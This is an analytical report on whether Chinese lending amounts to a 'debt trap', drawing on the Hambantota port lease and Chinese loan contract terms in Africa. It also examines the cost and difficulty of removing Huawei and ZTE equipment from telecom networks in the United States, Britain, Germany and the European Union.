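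The 99-year term is harder to defend. Sri Lanka had leased two terminals at Colombo to private investors for 35 years each, and Moramudali and Panduwawala call the longer term very unusual. Jones and Hameiri reply that Australia has leased five ports for 98 or 99 years. Either way, Sri Lanka gave up much more in 2017 than in 2014, when it offered one terminal for 35 years. The 2017 lease covered the whole port and an 800-hectare industrial zone, with a larger Chinese share, but Sri Lanka also received far more cash.

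Sri Lanka's financial distress probably explains much of the change. The government had falling reserves, an IMF programme and no Japanese or Indian bidder, so it had little room to refuse. Chinese lending contributed to that distress. In 2016, the year the two sides agreed the outline of the lease, China received 25 percent of Sri Lanka's foreign debt payments and bondholders 23 percent, although these figures leave out locally issued bonds that foreigners held. The port loans accounted for only 3.2 percent. According to reports citing Sri Lankan officials, China Merchants disputed the port's valuation and demanded more land. Buyers of any nationality press for better terms when a seller needs money quickly.

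### Warships and research ships

In 2020 Jones and Hameiri wrote that Chinese navy vessels could not use the port. The lease makes a committee of the Sri Lankan navy and police, the Ports Authority and a senior civil servant responsible for port security, and the Chinese-led company responsible only for security inside the port. Jones and Hameiri found no Chinese military activity there after the lease began, although American and Indian naval ships had visited.

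Two years later the Yuan Wang 5, a Chinese ship that can track satellites and missiles, arrived at the port. DW reported that Washington says the Chinese military operates ships of its class. Sri Lanka's foreign ministry had cleared the visit on 12 July 2022, three months after the default, on condition that the ship kept its tracking signal on and did no research in Sri Lankan waters, according to News First's *Sri Lanka allows Yuan Wang 5 to enter H'tota* (2022). After India publicly objected, the ministry asked China on 5 August to postpone the visit. The ship still docked on 16 August, with Sri Lanka's permission, and was due to stay until 22 August.

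The Sri Lankan outlet Counterpoint reported, without naming a source, that the Chinese ambassador had warned that refusing the ship would affect relations between the two countries. If the report is true, the visit is the closest thing to coercion in the Hambantota story, because Sri Lanka needed China's cooperation to restructure its debts. But the pressure would have come from the debts and the wider relationship, and would have had little to do with the lease. The foreign ministry, not the port company, decided whether the ship could enter, and a Chinese submarine had docked at Colombo in 2014, before the lease existed.

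In December 2023, Sri Lanka went further and announced a one-year ban on all foreign research ships from January 2024. The foreign minister told the Daily Mirror that the country needed time to build its own skills so it could take part in the research as an equal partner. The Sunday Times' *No foreign research vessels until Govt. finalises new SOP* instead attributes the ban to pressure from India and the United States over Chinese ships. Sri Lanka turned down a Chinese research ship in February 2024 and then let a German one dock, which drew a strong protest from the Chinese embassy, according to India Seatrade News.

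The government that took office later in 2024 let the ban lapse but held up permission for foreign research ships again in 2025 while it wrote new rules. The delay affected a United Nations research ship, which had reportedly gone elsewhere by the time the president stepped in to help it dock, according to The Diplomat's *Sri Lanka's Shifting Stance on Foreign Research Vessels* (2025). American warships also still visit Sri Lanka. The USS Canberra made its second visit of the year to Colombo in October 2026, according to Lanka Business Online's *USS Canberra Returns to Colombo for Second Visit in 2026* (2026).

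### The port as a business

Hambantota now has customers. In April 2024 it began moving containers between ships for MSC, one of the world's largest shipping lines, after attacks in the Red Sea disrupted the usual routes. The port handled 428,036 standard containers in 2025 and 574,196 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to the operator's figures in Daily FT's *HIPG crosses 1 m TEU milestone* (2026). The operator has committed $149 million to container equipment since 2024 and expects to have capacity for 2 million containers a year in early 2027, according to *Sri Lanka's Hambantota port eyes new opportunities* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

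The port is still small beside Colombo, which handled 6.41 million containers in transit between ships in the first ten months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Sri Lanka's Colombo Port transshipment volume rises 10 pct* (2026). It also relies heavily on one shipping line and on traffic that came partly because of trouble elsewhere. Ships are now returning to the Suez route, and the next few years will show whether that business lasts. The port company says it is well placed to serve those ships.

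In October 2026, China Merchants abandoned a $392 million logistics hub at Colombo after a three-year delay, according to Jaffna Monitor's *China Merchants Port Abandons $392 Million Logistics Hub at Colombo Port* (2026). Control of Hambantota remains a political question. In August 2026, an opinion column in Daily FT, *The case for returning Hambantota Port’s eastern expansion to Sri Lankan control* (2026), called for Sri Lanka to take back part of the port.

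### Which of the five links hold

The alleged debt trap requires a deliberately cheap offer, a buyer that cannot leave, a trigger, an unrelated demand and compliance with it. At Hambantota, only the later loans were cheap. The first charged about 6 percent interest, which was unlikely to entice a borrower. The later loans charged 2 percent, well below market rates, but they also won work for Chinese builders. No known document connects the low rates to a plan to control the port.

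Sri Lanka could not return the half-empty port and stop owing for it, and by 2016 it had found no bidder outside China. But the port loans were a small part of its payments, so most of the pressure came from its other debts. The lease now binds Sri Lanka more than the port loans do, because it runs for 99 years and the loans for 20 or less.

Sri Lanka had not missed a payment when it leased out the port, and a missed payment would not have given the lender a contractual right to it. Sri Lanka agreed to the lease because a crisis in its own finances, not any action by the lender, had left it short of dollars.

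There is also no good evidence that China demanded the port. Sri Lanka's ambassador to Beijing said that China "never asked" for it and that Sri Lanka proposed it. Officials who made an unpopular deal have reasons to say this, but the failed approaches to Japanese and Indian firms support their account. Sri Lanka therefore does not seem to have been complying with a demand, although it did accept terms that it might have refused in a better year.

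The Yuan Wang 5 visit fits the last two links better, if the report about the ambassador is accurate. Any such power had limits, though. Sri Lanka let another Chinese research ship dock in October 2023 but refused one in February 2024.

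## Chinese loans in Africa: what the contracts let the lender do

The loans behind Hambantota port gave the lender no right to take it, but one port is limited evidence about a lender that works all over the world. Africa provides more evidence, because Chinese lenders signed about $148 billion of loan commitments with governments and state-owned companies there between 2000 and 2018, and some of those borrowers later struggled to pay. *Debt Relief with Chinese Characteristics* (Acker, Brautigam and Huang, 2020) examines what the lenders did next.

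### When borrowers could not pay

The three researchers, then at Johns Hopkins University, used a database of more than 1,000 Chinese loans in 49 African countries. Between 2000 and 2019 the lenders cancelled at least $3.4 billion of African debt and restructured or refinanced about $15 billion more, across at least 26 loans. No lender had seized an asset in the 16 restructuring cases the researchers found. They also found no lender that had sued an African government, taken one to arbitration or charged penalty interest, although the contracts usually allow arbitration.

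The totals make the relief look more generous than it was. Nearly all the cancelled debt came from old interest-free aid loans that were already in default. On loans that carried interest, the lenders usually gave borrowers more time and seldom reduced the amount owed. A government in debt trouble also had to bargain with each lender separately, and more than 30 Chinese banks and companies have lent to African governments.

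Western governments have sometimes been harsher than Chinese lenders. Many of them negotiate debt relief through the Paris Club, an informal group of 22 creditor countries, which has usually charged penalties on late payments. By 2010 Sudan owed Austria, Denmark and Belgium $4.5 billion, but had borrowed only a fifth of that. During the pandemic, the G20 group of large economies let poor countries postpone debt payments. Chinese creditors held 30 percent of the debt but granted 63 percent of the postponements in 2020 and 2021, according to *Integrating China into Multilateral Debt Relief* (Brautigam and Huang, 2023).

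This record is strong evidence against a pattern of seizures, at least up to 2019. It is weaker evidence about whether lenders applied pressure, because Chinese lenders prefer to renegotiate quietly with one borrower at a time, and a favour granted in those talks might never become public. The contracts are better evidence of each side's bargaining strength.

### Two collections of contracts

Few outsiders had read a Chinese loan contract until AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary, began gathering them from official registers, parliamentary websites and other public sources. *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2022) examines 100 of them, signed between 2000 and 2020 with 24 countries and worth $36.6 billion. Almost half were with African governments. Most of the 100 came from two state-owned banks, China Exim Bank and China Development Bank (CDB), which makes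 fewer but larger loans. The paper compares them with 142 contracts between Cameroon and 28 other lenders, because Cameroon was the only developing country that had published its loan contracts with every kind of foreign lender.

| Term | Chinese contracts | Comparison contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower must keep the whole contract secret | All China Exim Bank contracts since 2014 | 2 of 142 |
| Special bank account that secures repayment | 30% (55% by value) | 3 of 142 |
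| Borrower must keep the loan out of joint debt relief | 74% | None from private lenders or governments outside the Paris Club |
| Default on another lender's loan counts as default on this one | 98% | All commercial banks, 62% of rich-country governments, 11% of multilateral lenders |
| Lender may end the loan after a change of law or policy | More than 90% | Standard for commercial banks, rare for governments |

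The sample covers about 5 percent of China's estimated lending and includes only contracts that were already public. But each Chinese bank uses much the same form for every country, so the contracts that remain secret probably look similar. The main findings also hold when Gelpern and colleagues compare only loans to Cameroon. Their work received money from the British foreign ministry and, indirectly, the American aid agency, neither of which is neutral. AidData has put the contracts online, so critics can check the results against the originals.

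The second, broader collection, *How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025), draws on company accounts, bond prospectuses and IMF reports as well as contracts. It covers 620 secured loans to governments and state-owned companies in 57 developing and emerging economies. The loans were worth $418 billion in 2021 dollars, or 46 percent of Chinese lending to such borrowers between 2000 and 2021.

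Acker and colleagues wrote that their African data did not support the idea that Chinese loans often use national assets as collateral. The 2025 figure differs mostly because it follows a broader World Bank and IMF definition, which includes any arrangement giving the lender practical control over a borrower's money, even if the borrower never formally pledged it. Bank deposits back 84 percent of the secured lending by value, while land and buildings back 5 percent. A Chinese lender could still, in principle, claim a power station in a few countries, such as Ghana, where the Bui hydroelectric plant is mortgaged.

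Lenders have also continued to secure loans since the lending boom ended. AidData has collected government and state-company loan contracts from 2022 to 2025, and 45 percent of them are secured.

### How the terms work

A typical revenue account for a country that exports oil or minerals works like this:

1. The government borrows from a Chinese state bank to build, say, roads. Its state oil company signs a separate contract to sell oil to a Chinese state-owned buyer, often for 10 to 30 years.
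2. The buyer pays for the oil into a special account, usually in China and often at the lending bank itself.
3. An account agreement sets a minimum balance and limits what the oil company can withdraw.
4. If the government misses a loan payment, the bank deducts what it is owed from the account.

The lender can collect from the account without going to court, because Chinese law lets a bank set a customer's debts against the customer's deposits. It also does not have to register its claim, as it would with a mortgage, so other lenders may not know the account exists. Gelpern and colleagues found the account's location for 306 loans. Of these, 79 percent used an account at a bank in China, and 74 percent used one at the bank that made the loan, either CDB or China Exim Bank.

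The sums in these accounts are large for poor countries. In 14 countries, most of them low-income commodity exporters, the accounts held on average the equivalent of 24 percent of a year's payments on all foreign public debt. Equatorial Guinea has to keep an amount equal to at least 30 percent of its debt to China Exim Bank in one account and its next half-yearly payment in another. On a debt of $1 billion, it would have to leave more than $300 million untouched. This matters most in a crisis, when a government short of dollars cannot use the money to buy medicine and fuel or pay other creditors. In 2025 the IMF called it critical to return surplus money in one such account to a borrower under financial stress.

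The account also makes the lender's threats more believable, because the lender can easily block withdrawals from an account at its own bank. A lender that seized a port would have to run or sell it in a now hostile country, with the world's press watching. Anna Gelpern, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Kiel Institute, a German research centre, that these payment arrangements give creditors "leverage in the relationship as well as a source of repayment".

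China was not the first lender to control an account holding a borrower's revenue. When the United States rescued Mexico in the mid-1990s, it required Mexico's oil revenue to pass through an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The World Bank went further in Chad, where it had helped finance an oil pipeline. In 2006, after Chad changed its law on how to spend the oil money, the World Bank froze the London account that held the money, and the two sides reached a settlement later that year. The World Bank wanted the money to reduce poverty, but it was still using control of an account to influence a government's budget. A later review judged the arrangement fragile and ultimately ineffective.

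A **cross-default clause** lets a lender treat a default on somebody else's loan as a default on its own. Suppose a country owes five lenders $200 million each and misses a $10 million payment to one of them. If all five contracts have a broad version of the clause, all five lenders can demand full repayment at once, a total of $1 billion. Although none of them would expect to receive the money, the clause is meant to stop the country from settling with one lender while the others wait.

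Commercial banks use this clause routinely, but about half of CDB's contracts are unusual in extending it to the treatment of Chinese businesses. Under its 2010 loan to Ecuador, the bank could declare a default if any Ecuadorean public body took a measure that singled out a Chinese company and put it at a disadvantage. A dispute over a mining licence could therefore endanger an unrelated loan.

CDB has used this kind of clause at least once, in Argentina. In 2016 a new Argentine government tried, for environmental reasons, to cancel two dams in Patagonia that Chinese banks were financing with a $4.7 billion loan. CDB pointed out that cancelling the dams would allow it to cancel a separate $2 billion railway loan, and threatened to do so. The government quickly reversed course.

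This is the clearest case of pressure in either collection because it involves a trigger, a threat and compliance, although the letter may not have been the government's only reason for changing its mind. Whether the demand was unrelated is debatable, since the bank wanted Argentina to keep a contract it had signed. But the bank used a railway loan to protect a dam project, and the Argentine government lost some of its freedom to decide an environmental question.

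Since 2014, China Exim Bank's standard confidentiality clause has forbidden the borrower to disclose anything about the loan to a third party without the bank's consent, unless the law requires it. Other lenders cannot tell how much the country owes or who will be paid first, so they may charge more interest or, in a crisis, refuse to grant debt relief that might go to pay the hidden creditor. The clause can also keep voters from learning about the loan and judging it.

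When journalists in Ecuador released a video revealing the terms of an oil-backed loan, the China Development Bank's representative complained to the finance ministry, called for an investigation into the leak and hinted that future loans were at risk. But borrowing governments often like secrecy as much as their lenders do. In 2018 Ghana signed a $2 billion deal with the Chinese builder Sinohydro, to be repaid from sales of refined bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. Its finance minister told parliament that the deal would not add to the national debt, and the government left it out of its debt reports for several years. Ghana still has no refinery, so taxpayers owe the money.

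Under the exception for disclosure required by law, borrowers could publish their loan contracts if their parliaments made publication compulsory. But many Chinese loans now pass through shell companies in places with strict banking secrecy, according to William & Mary (2025).

**A cancellation clause** lets the lender end the loan and demand its money back after a change in law or policy. Commercial banks have long used such clauses to protect themselves against new banking rules or sanctions. But when a state owns the lender, that state can make the change that triggers the clause. Most China Exim Bank contracts apply the clause only if the change makes it impossible for one side to meet its obligations. The terms of its non-concessional loans are usually looser. Under an $85 million loan to Uganda for electricity substations, the bank can demand early repayment if it decides that the loan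 is contrary to "any directive of any agency".

CDB's contracts are more openly political. All its contracts in the sample, except those for two loans made jointly with other Chinese banks, treat a break in diplomatic relations with Beijing as a default. A government that switched recognition to Taiwan might therefore have to repay the whole loan at once. India's export-import bank was the only lender in the comparison group with a similar term.

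All these powers may be weaker in practice than on paper. Gelpern and colleagues did not study enforcement systematically, and they doubt that a court in a major financial centre would uphold some of the terms, especially the promise to stay out of joint debt relief. Even an unenforceable promise can make a finance ministry cautious, particularly if the lender also holds the government's cash.

### Angola, Kenya, Uganda and Zambia

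China Exim Bank first tried the shared revenue account in Angola in 2004. The bank agreed to lend the finance ministry $2 billion for infrastructure, while the state oil company, Sonangol, contracted to sell oil to Unipec, China's largest state-owned oil buyer. Revenue from the oil secured loans for many projects unrelated to oil. This had an obvious appeal for a government just out of a long civil war, because its oil was more convincing security than its roads. But the lender keeps its hold on the revenue until the borrower has repaid the last loan under the agreement, which can take decades.

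The bank later used the same model in six other African countries, including the Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and South Sudan. Governments could refuse these terms, at least before they had spent the money. Chad signed a $2 billion agreement in 2011 but cancelled it in 2013, after the IMF warned that it would put the bank ahead of other creditors and break regional currency rules. Niger also cancelled an agreement.

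In Kenya the argument has been about the port of Mombasa. In 2014 the government took two loans totaling $3.5 billion from China Exim Bank to build a railway from Mombasa to Nairobi. In 2018 the credit-rating company Moody's named Kenya among the countries most at risk of losing control of ports or railways to Chinese lenders, and many Kenyans came to believe that the port was security for the loans.

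The loan agreements, which President William Ruto's government published in 2022, list a railway development fund, two bank accounts and a freight contract with the port authority as security, but not the port itself. Under the freight contract, the port authority promised to send a minimum amount of cargo by rail each year, rising to 7.5 million tonnes, and to pay for any shortfall. This gives the authority a strong reason to push importers towards the railway even if lorries would suit them better. But the authority owes any shortfall payment to Kenya's own railway company, as an ordinary unsecured debt.

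The accounts have not worked as designed either. According to a near-final draft of the account agreement, they had to hold $500 million between them once repayments began. They held about $288 million in June 2020 and $193 million in June 2022. By mid-2024 the railway company owed the Kenyan Treasury about $1.3 billion in missed payments on the money the Treasury had passed on to it. Some evidence suggests that Kenya paid China Exim Bank late and incurred penalty interest, although the Treasury denied in 2022 that it had defaulted.

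The low balances alone would normally have let the lender declare a default, but as far as Gelpern and colleagues could discover, it did not demand early repayment or use any other contractual remedy. One reason may be that the accounts are, unusually, at a Kenyan bank partly owned by the Kenyan government. The clause meant to give the lender a legal claim on the accounts is also badly garbled.

Uganda faced a similar rumour about Entebbe, its main international airport, after borrowing from China Exim Bank to expand it, but it has kept the airport. The published account agreement ties up public money held at Stanbic Bank Uganda. The way the government signed it is more troubling than the rumour. Parliament approved the loan in July 2015, but the government signed the account agreement that December without putting it to a parliamentary vote. The agreement's duty of secrecy "shall endure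 in perpetuity", and the parties may not make press statements about it. In 2019 the auditor-general criticised the finance ministry for accepting account requirements that strained the country's cash flow.

Zambia shows how delay can hurt a borrower. It stopped paying its foreign bondholders in November 2020 and asked for relief under the Common Framework, a new G20 process meant to get China and the Paris Club to negotiate debt relief together. In early 2021 the bondholders refused to continue negotiating, saying they did not know enough about what Zambia owed China. Whatever the contracts allowed Zambia to disclose, secrecy had made its other creditors suspicious when the country needed their trust.

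Zambia could not borrow normally for more than three years. It reached a preliminary deal with the IMF in December 2021, but the IMF did not approve the money until August 2022, after the official creditors had promised relief. Those creditors, the largest of which was China, agreed on terms in June 2023. That November they rejected Zambia's first deal with its bondholders as too generous to them, and a revised deal took effect only in 2024.

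A creditor whose consent is needed can use delay to press for better repayment terms, because each month of delay hurts the borrower more than the creditor. A lender that holds some of the borrower's cash can wait longer. But there is no good evidence that China held up Zambia's restructuring to obtain anything other than better treatment of its loans. The bondholders, who were bargaining for the same thing, also contributed to the delay.

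### Priority without seizure

People who reject the debt-trap story can fairly say that researchers have looked hard for asset seizures in Africa and found none, that China Exim Bank let Kenya breach its account terms for years, and that most of the individual clauses are familiar from commercial lending. Chinese loans are also generally cheaper than market finance for countries that few others will lend to on that scale, and a lender that takes such risks will want protection. In the contracts that Gelpern and colleagues examined, 76 percent of the Chinese loans charged 3 percent interest or less, compared with 81 percent of the other lenders' loans, so Chinese lenders do not seem to have attracted borrowers with unusually low rates.

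Critics can accept all of this and still reasonably object that the lender gains priority from the day the first oil payment enters the account, whether or not the borrower defaults. The lender is then paid ahead of other creditors, who often don't know it, and ahead of the teachers and hospitals that depend on the same revenue. The terms also limit what a government can decide, as Argentina found with its dams. A lender with this much control over cash has little reason to seize a port, so the lack of seizures is weak evidence about how much power it has.

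The evidence for the second argument is stronger on repayment priority than on political influence. Hundreds of loans give Chinese lenders first claim on a borrower's money. The two collections contain only a couple of documented threats, in Argentina and Ecuador, and in both cases the bank was protecting its own business. Confidentiality clauses may hide others. On the present evidence, though, these terms are usually meant to get Chinese lenders paid first.

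Arguments about Chinese lending have focused on ports and airports, which are visible and easy to understand, but most of the lender's power has come from less visible contract terms. The same can be true of any contract, including a licence or service agreement for an AI model. A buyer should find out which events let the supplier stop providing the model, whether the supplier or its government can cause those events, and whether a dispute over one deal can spread to another. It also matters who has practical control during a dispute. Kenya's accounts were in Nairobi, so when the balances fell far below the minimum, the lender could not simply take what was left.

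## How Huawei equipment spread and what it costs to remove

The Chinese state banks that financed railways and roads in Africa also lent money to foreign phone companies to buy equipment from Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival, ZTE. Several rich countries that bought the same equipment, often without such loans, now want it out of their networks. They fear that Beijing could make the suppliers spy on calls or shut networks down, which Huawei denies. Their removal programmes provide evidence on two parts of the claimed trap, the cheap offer and the difficulty of leaving.

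A mobile network has two main parts. The core is a small set of central computers that identify customers and route their calls and data. The radio access network is the equipment on thousands of masts and rooftops that exchanges signals with phones. Most of the remaining Chinese equipment in Europe's mobile networks is in the radio access network, which also accounts for most of the cost of removal.

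### Price, credit and speed

In 2004 China Development Bank agreed to offer up to $10 billion of credit to Huawei's foreign customers, and in 2009 it raised the limit on this credit to $30 billion. Under such a deal, the bank in effect pays Huawei for the equipment, and the phone company repays the bank over several years, partly from the new network's income. A phone company in a poor country could therefore build a national network with little cash of its own.

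In 2006 Ethiopia's state phone company made ZTE its sole supplier in return for about $1.5 billion of Chinese finance, and in 2013 it split another $1.6 billion of Chinese-financed work between ZTE and Huawei. It could still change suppliers, and it gave part of ZTE's share to the Swedish company Ericsson after a dispute over the cost of an upgrade.

State support, including credit, also helped Huawei charge less. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal estimated the tax breaks, cheap land, grants and state loans available to the company and its customers since the 1990s at as much as $75 billion. It reported that this support helped Huawei undercut its rivals by about 30 percent. Huawei rejected the figure. Sweden and Finland also back loans to buyers of Ericsson and Nokia equipment, but they follow limits on export credit that most rich countries accept and China does not.

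The product was also good. Huawei's large engineering workforce would adapt equipment for a single customer and install it quickly. The company also sought out small operators that bigger suppliers neglected, including rural phone companies in the United States. In 2008 it began selling SingleRAN, which ran several generations of mobile service from one set of equipment and saved operators space, power and maintenance.

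Huawei offered its equipment cheaply, supported by state money aimed at foreign buyers. But no public document connects the discounts to a plan for later influence, and wanting to take customers from Ericsson and Nokia would have been reason enough to offer them.

### Why a 5G network had to match the 4G one

Any phone works on any mast because international standards set how the two communicate. Standards also cover the connection between the masts and the core. An operator can therefore buy its core from one maker and its radios from another, but mixing makers within the radio network is difficult.

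At each site a baseband unit, which is a specialised computer, prepares the signal and sends it to radio units near the antennas. Makers use their own versions of the link between the two, so an operator normally has to buy both from the same company. The next generation then adds another tie. Most operators launched 5G in a form called non-standalone, which works in three steps:

1. The phone connects to the 4G equipment at the site.
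2. The 4G equipment sets up the connection and tells the phone which 5G signal to use.
3. The 5G equipment carries most of the data, while the 4G equipment continues to manage the connection.

The 4G and 5G equipment have to coordinate constantly. The standards describe how, but makers implemented the details differently, so in practice an operator had to buy both from the same maker. An operator with Huawei 4G could either buy Huawei 5G or buy another maker's 5G and replace its 4G equipment too. If the same Huawei cabinet also ran its 2G and 3G services, the operator had to replace the equipment for those as well.

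This gave the existing supplier a large advantage in bidding for the 5G contract. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5G equipment costs €30,000 a site from any maker and that new 4G equipment costs €20,000. Huawei can add 5G to its own site for €30,000, while Ericsson has to supply both 4G and 5G equipment for €50,000. To match Huawei's price, Ericsson would have to cut its own by 40 percent. Ericsson has the same advantage at sites where it supplied the 4G.

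Replacing the equipment is also hard to schedule. Calls pass between neighbouring masts as callers move, which works best when one maker supplies all the masts, so operators usually replace equipment a whole district at a time. A few operators cannot run their old and new networks at the same time. Gogo, which provides internet service to business aircraft, told American regulators that it is one of them, so it has to finish the software, flight tests and aircraft installations before switching the whole country over.

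Newer technology makes it easier to mix suppliers. Standalone 5G has its own core and does not need 4G to manage the connection, and a project called Open RAN publishes common rules for the link between baseband and radio units. Neither changes the equipment already on the masts. According to Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that has campaigned against Chinese equipment for years, suppliers other than Huawei and ZTE provided more than 95 percent of the mobile cores in the European Union at the start of 2026, but only about 70 percent of the 5G radio equipment.

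### The American programme

The United States pays phone companies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment under a programme known as rip and replace. Congress provided $1.9 billion for it at the end of 2020, according to the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator. The estimated cost rose from $1.8 billion to $5.6 billion by February 2022, as Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022) noted. After reviewing the applications, the FCC approved $4.98 billion.

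The FCC did not have enough money, so it could promise each small carrier (one with two million customers or fewer when it applied) only 39.5 percent of its approved costs. Many carriers could not start or finish the work with that amount. In December 2024 Congress allowed the FCC to borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and the FCC did so in March 2025. Small carriers then had full funding and a deadline of 8 May 2026.

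By mid-June 2026, carriers had certified 53 of the 126 small-carrier projects as complete, or 42 percent. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compared this with 13 the previous December. But 13 was the number of projects that had started the final paperwork, according to the same outlet's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*, and the matching figure for June was 22.

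Carriers gave these reasons for delay in the 80 most recent status updates, and all of them had become more common since December except permits, for which the FCC gave no earlier figure:

| Reason for delay | Share of carriers, spring 2026 | Share in the December 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Late or scarce equipment | 35% | 17% |
| Too few qualified workers | 15% | 9% |
| Weather | 15% | 4% |
| Permits and access to sites | 11% | Not given |

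The FCC's May order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), describes many mundane cases. Northern Michigan University was waiting for steel for its last three towers. Nemont, a telephone cooperative, had to send back a truckload of equipment damaged on the road. Pine Telephone began installing a router its supplier had specified and found that it did not work with the company's network.

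The AI boom is one cause of the shortages. Viaero Wireless said data centres were competing with it for power distribution units. Another carrier, Advantage Cellular, said a national memory shortage had delayed delivery of its last three pieces of equipment.

Advantage and Nemont had already removed all their Chinese equipment and only had to finish the replacement network. The count of 53 therefore understates how much the programme has achieved for security, if removal is the point, but it is a poor guide to how much longer the work will take. The FCC granted 26 extensions in May and said it expected no more to be necessary. In September, the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks* (2026) granted four more. One went to NfinityLink, which had already received extra time in May and now has until March 2027. NfinityLink told the FCC that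 a vendor might need up to 12 months to deliver core equipment because data centres were buying so much of it. Most other small carriers had until 8 November 2026, and the FCC must give Congress its next progress count in December.

The final cost is still unknown. By 29 May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion of claims, 30 percent of the approved estimates. The estimates average at most $39.5 million for each of the 126 projects, or slightly less excluding Level 3, a larger carrier. A carrier with 20,000 customers and an average project would spend about $2,000 per customer. Congress had to pay because a small rural company could not recover that much from its customers' bills.

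In September 2026 the FCC repaid the $3.08 billion loan early. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reported that the money came from a June auction of radio frequencies that raised $3.572 billion. The public still bears the cost, because auction income would ordinarily go to the Treasury.

The American removal programme is a poor guide to what a national operator would pay. It covers sparse rural networks, a university, a school district and an aircraft service, and it pays for towers and power systems that a city operator already has. The country's three biggest mobile companies had bought little or nothing from Huawei and did not need the programme's funding.

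### Britain, Canada and Germany

Among the countries that acted early to remove Huawei equipment, Britain set the longest timetable. In January 2020 the government barred Huawei from the core of 5G networks and limited it to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts. In July, after new American export controls put Huawei's supply of chips in doubt, it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had. Ministers estimated that the 2020 decisions would together cost up to £2 billion, about £30 per person, and delay 5G by two to three years.

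Operators had some influence on the timetable. A few days before the announcement, the technology chief of BT, Britain's largest phone company, told members of parliament that removing all Huawei equipment within three years would black out service for customers across the country. He asked for at least five years and preferably seven. The government gave operators about seven and a half.

In January 2020, BT estimated that the first, milder restrictions would cost it £500 million over five years. In July it said it could cover full removal with the same sum. Strand Consult calculates that this sum, £100 million a year, was about 2.4 percent of BT's annual network investment, and notes that BT described much of it as planned spending brought forward. These estimates date from the time of the decision and are not directly comparable with the government's £2 billion, which covers every operator.

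Canada announced a similar ban in 2022, under which operators would have to remove older 4G equipment by the end of 2027. Legree reported on 3 December 2026 that Bell and Telus, two of the country's largest phone companies, would not commit to the original deadline (*Bell, Telus unclear on timeline for removing Huawei equipment*).

Germany did much less. In July 2024 its interior ministry signed agreements with the three main operators, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. They promised to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026 and to replace the Chinese software that manages their radio and transport networks by the end of 2029. The radios and antennas can stay. Critics worry about those radios, while supporters of the compromise argue that whoever controls the management software controls the equipment. The compromise also kept the cost low, because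 it left in place the part of the network that is hardest to change.

Strand Consult estimates that about 46,000 German mobile sites, 58 percent of the total, still use Huawei 5G radio equipment, and that replacing it would cost about €50,000 a site. The total is €2.3 billion, which Strand Consult rounds up to €2.5 billion, or about €29 a person, and considers manageable. Deutsche Telekom's share would be €1.1 billion, more than three and a half times the estimated €300 million it spends on radio equipment in Germany each year. Replacing the equipment over three years would cost the company about €370 million a year, on top of any other radio work.

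### The European proposal

The European Commission wants to make removal compulsory across the European Union. Since January 2020 the EU has asked governments to restrict suppliers they consider high-risk, through a set of agreed but voluntary measures called the 5G Toolbox. Some governments acted on it and others did little. On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would require operators to phase out these suppliers' components from key parts of 5G networks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 European Commission proposes mandatory phase out* (2026).

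Under the January draft, the three-year period starts when the Commission designates a supplier, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026). The Commission could first designate a whole country as a cybersecurity risk and then restrict any supplier based in or controlled from that country. The draft names no company, as Paperjam's *Turning away from Huawei* points out, so nobody can know the cost until the Commission decides which suppliers to list.

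Member states seem to have weakened the plan since then. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) reported on 3 December that they had dropped the power to designate countries. Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine*, 2026). Without the country list, the Commission would probably have to make its case against each supplier separately, which is slower and easier to challenge. The European Parliament also has to agree to the law. Its research service found that the Commission had made a strong case for reform but left gaps in its analysis (Digital Watch, *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*). Strand Consult expects the law to take effect in 2028, which would put the final removals in about 2031.

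### Three forecasts of the European bill

In July 2026, GSMA Intelligence's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026) estimated that removal would cost €30–40 billion. GSMA Intelligence is the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body, and seven operator groups paid for the study, including Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone, two of the companies with the most Huawei equipment to replace. The estimate is about three times the Commission's, which was €3.4–4.3 billion a year for three years, or roughly €10–13 billion. *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (Huang, 2026) explains that much of the gap comes from what each estimate covers. The Commission counted only mobile networks, while GSMA Intelligence also counted fixed broadband, at about €5 billion, and the transport networks that carry traffic between sites, at €9–12 billion. For mobile networks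 alone, GSMA Intelligence's estimate is €16–22 billion, about two-thirds more than the Commission's when the midpoints are compared.

Its method explains part of what remains. The seven groups, which serve nearly half the EU's mobile connections, each estimated their own replacement costs. For the high figure, GSMA Intelligence assumed that every other operator would face the same average cost per connection. For the low figure, it excluded operators with no sign of having launched a network with Chinese equipment in the past ten years. In its database, 71 percent of the surveyed operators had launched one, compared with 51 percent of the rest, so the high figure is probably too high. Even the low figure treats an operator with a little Huawei equipment the same as one with a lot. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out disruption, the remaining book value of the scrapped equipment, and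 passive parts such as antennas and batteries, some of which operators would also have to replace.

Strand Consult's figure for removal in Germany, where 58 percent of sites have Huawei radios, is €29 a person. Scaling that to the EU average of about 30 percent gives roughly €15 a person, or nearly €7 billion. GSMA Intelligence's estimate for mobile networks is two and a half to three times that, and the Commission's is between the two. However, Strand Consult counts only 5G radio equipment, while GSMA Intelligence also counts the core and management systems.

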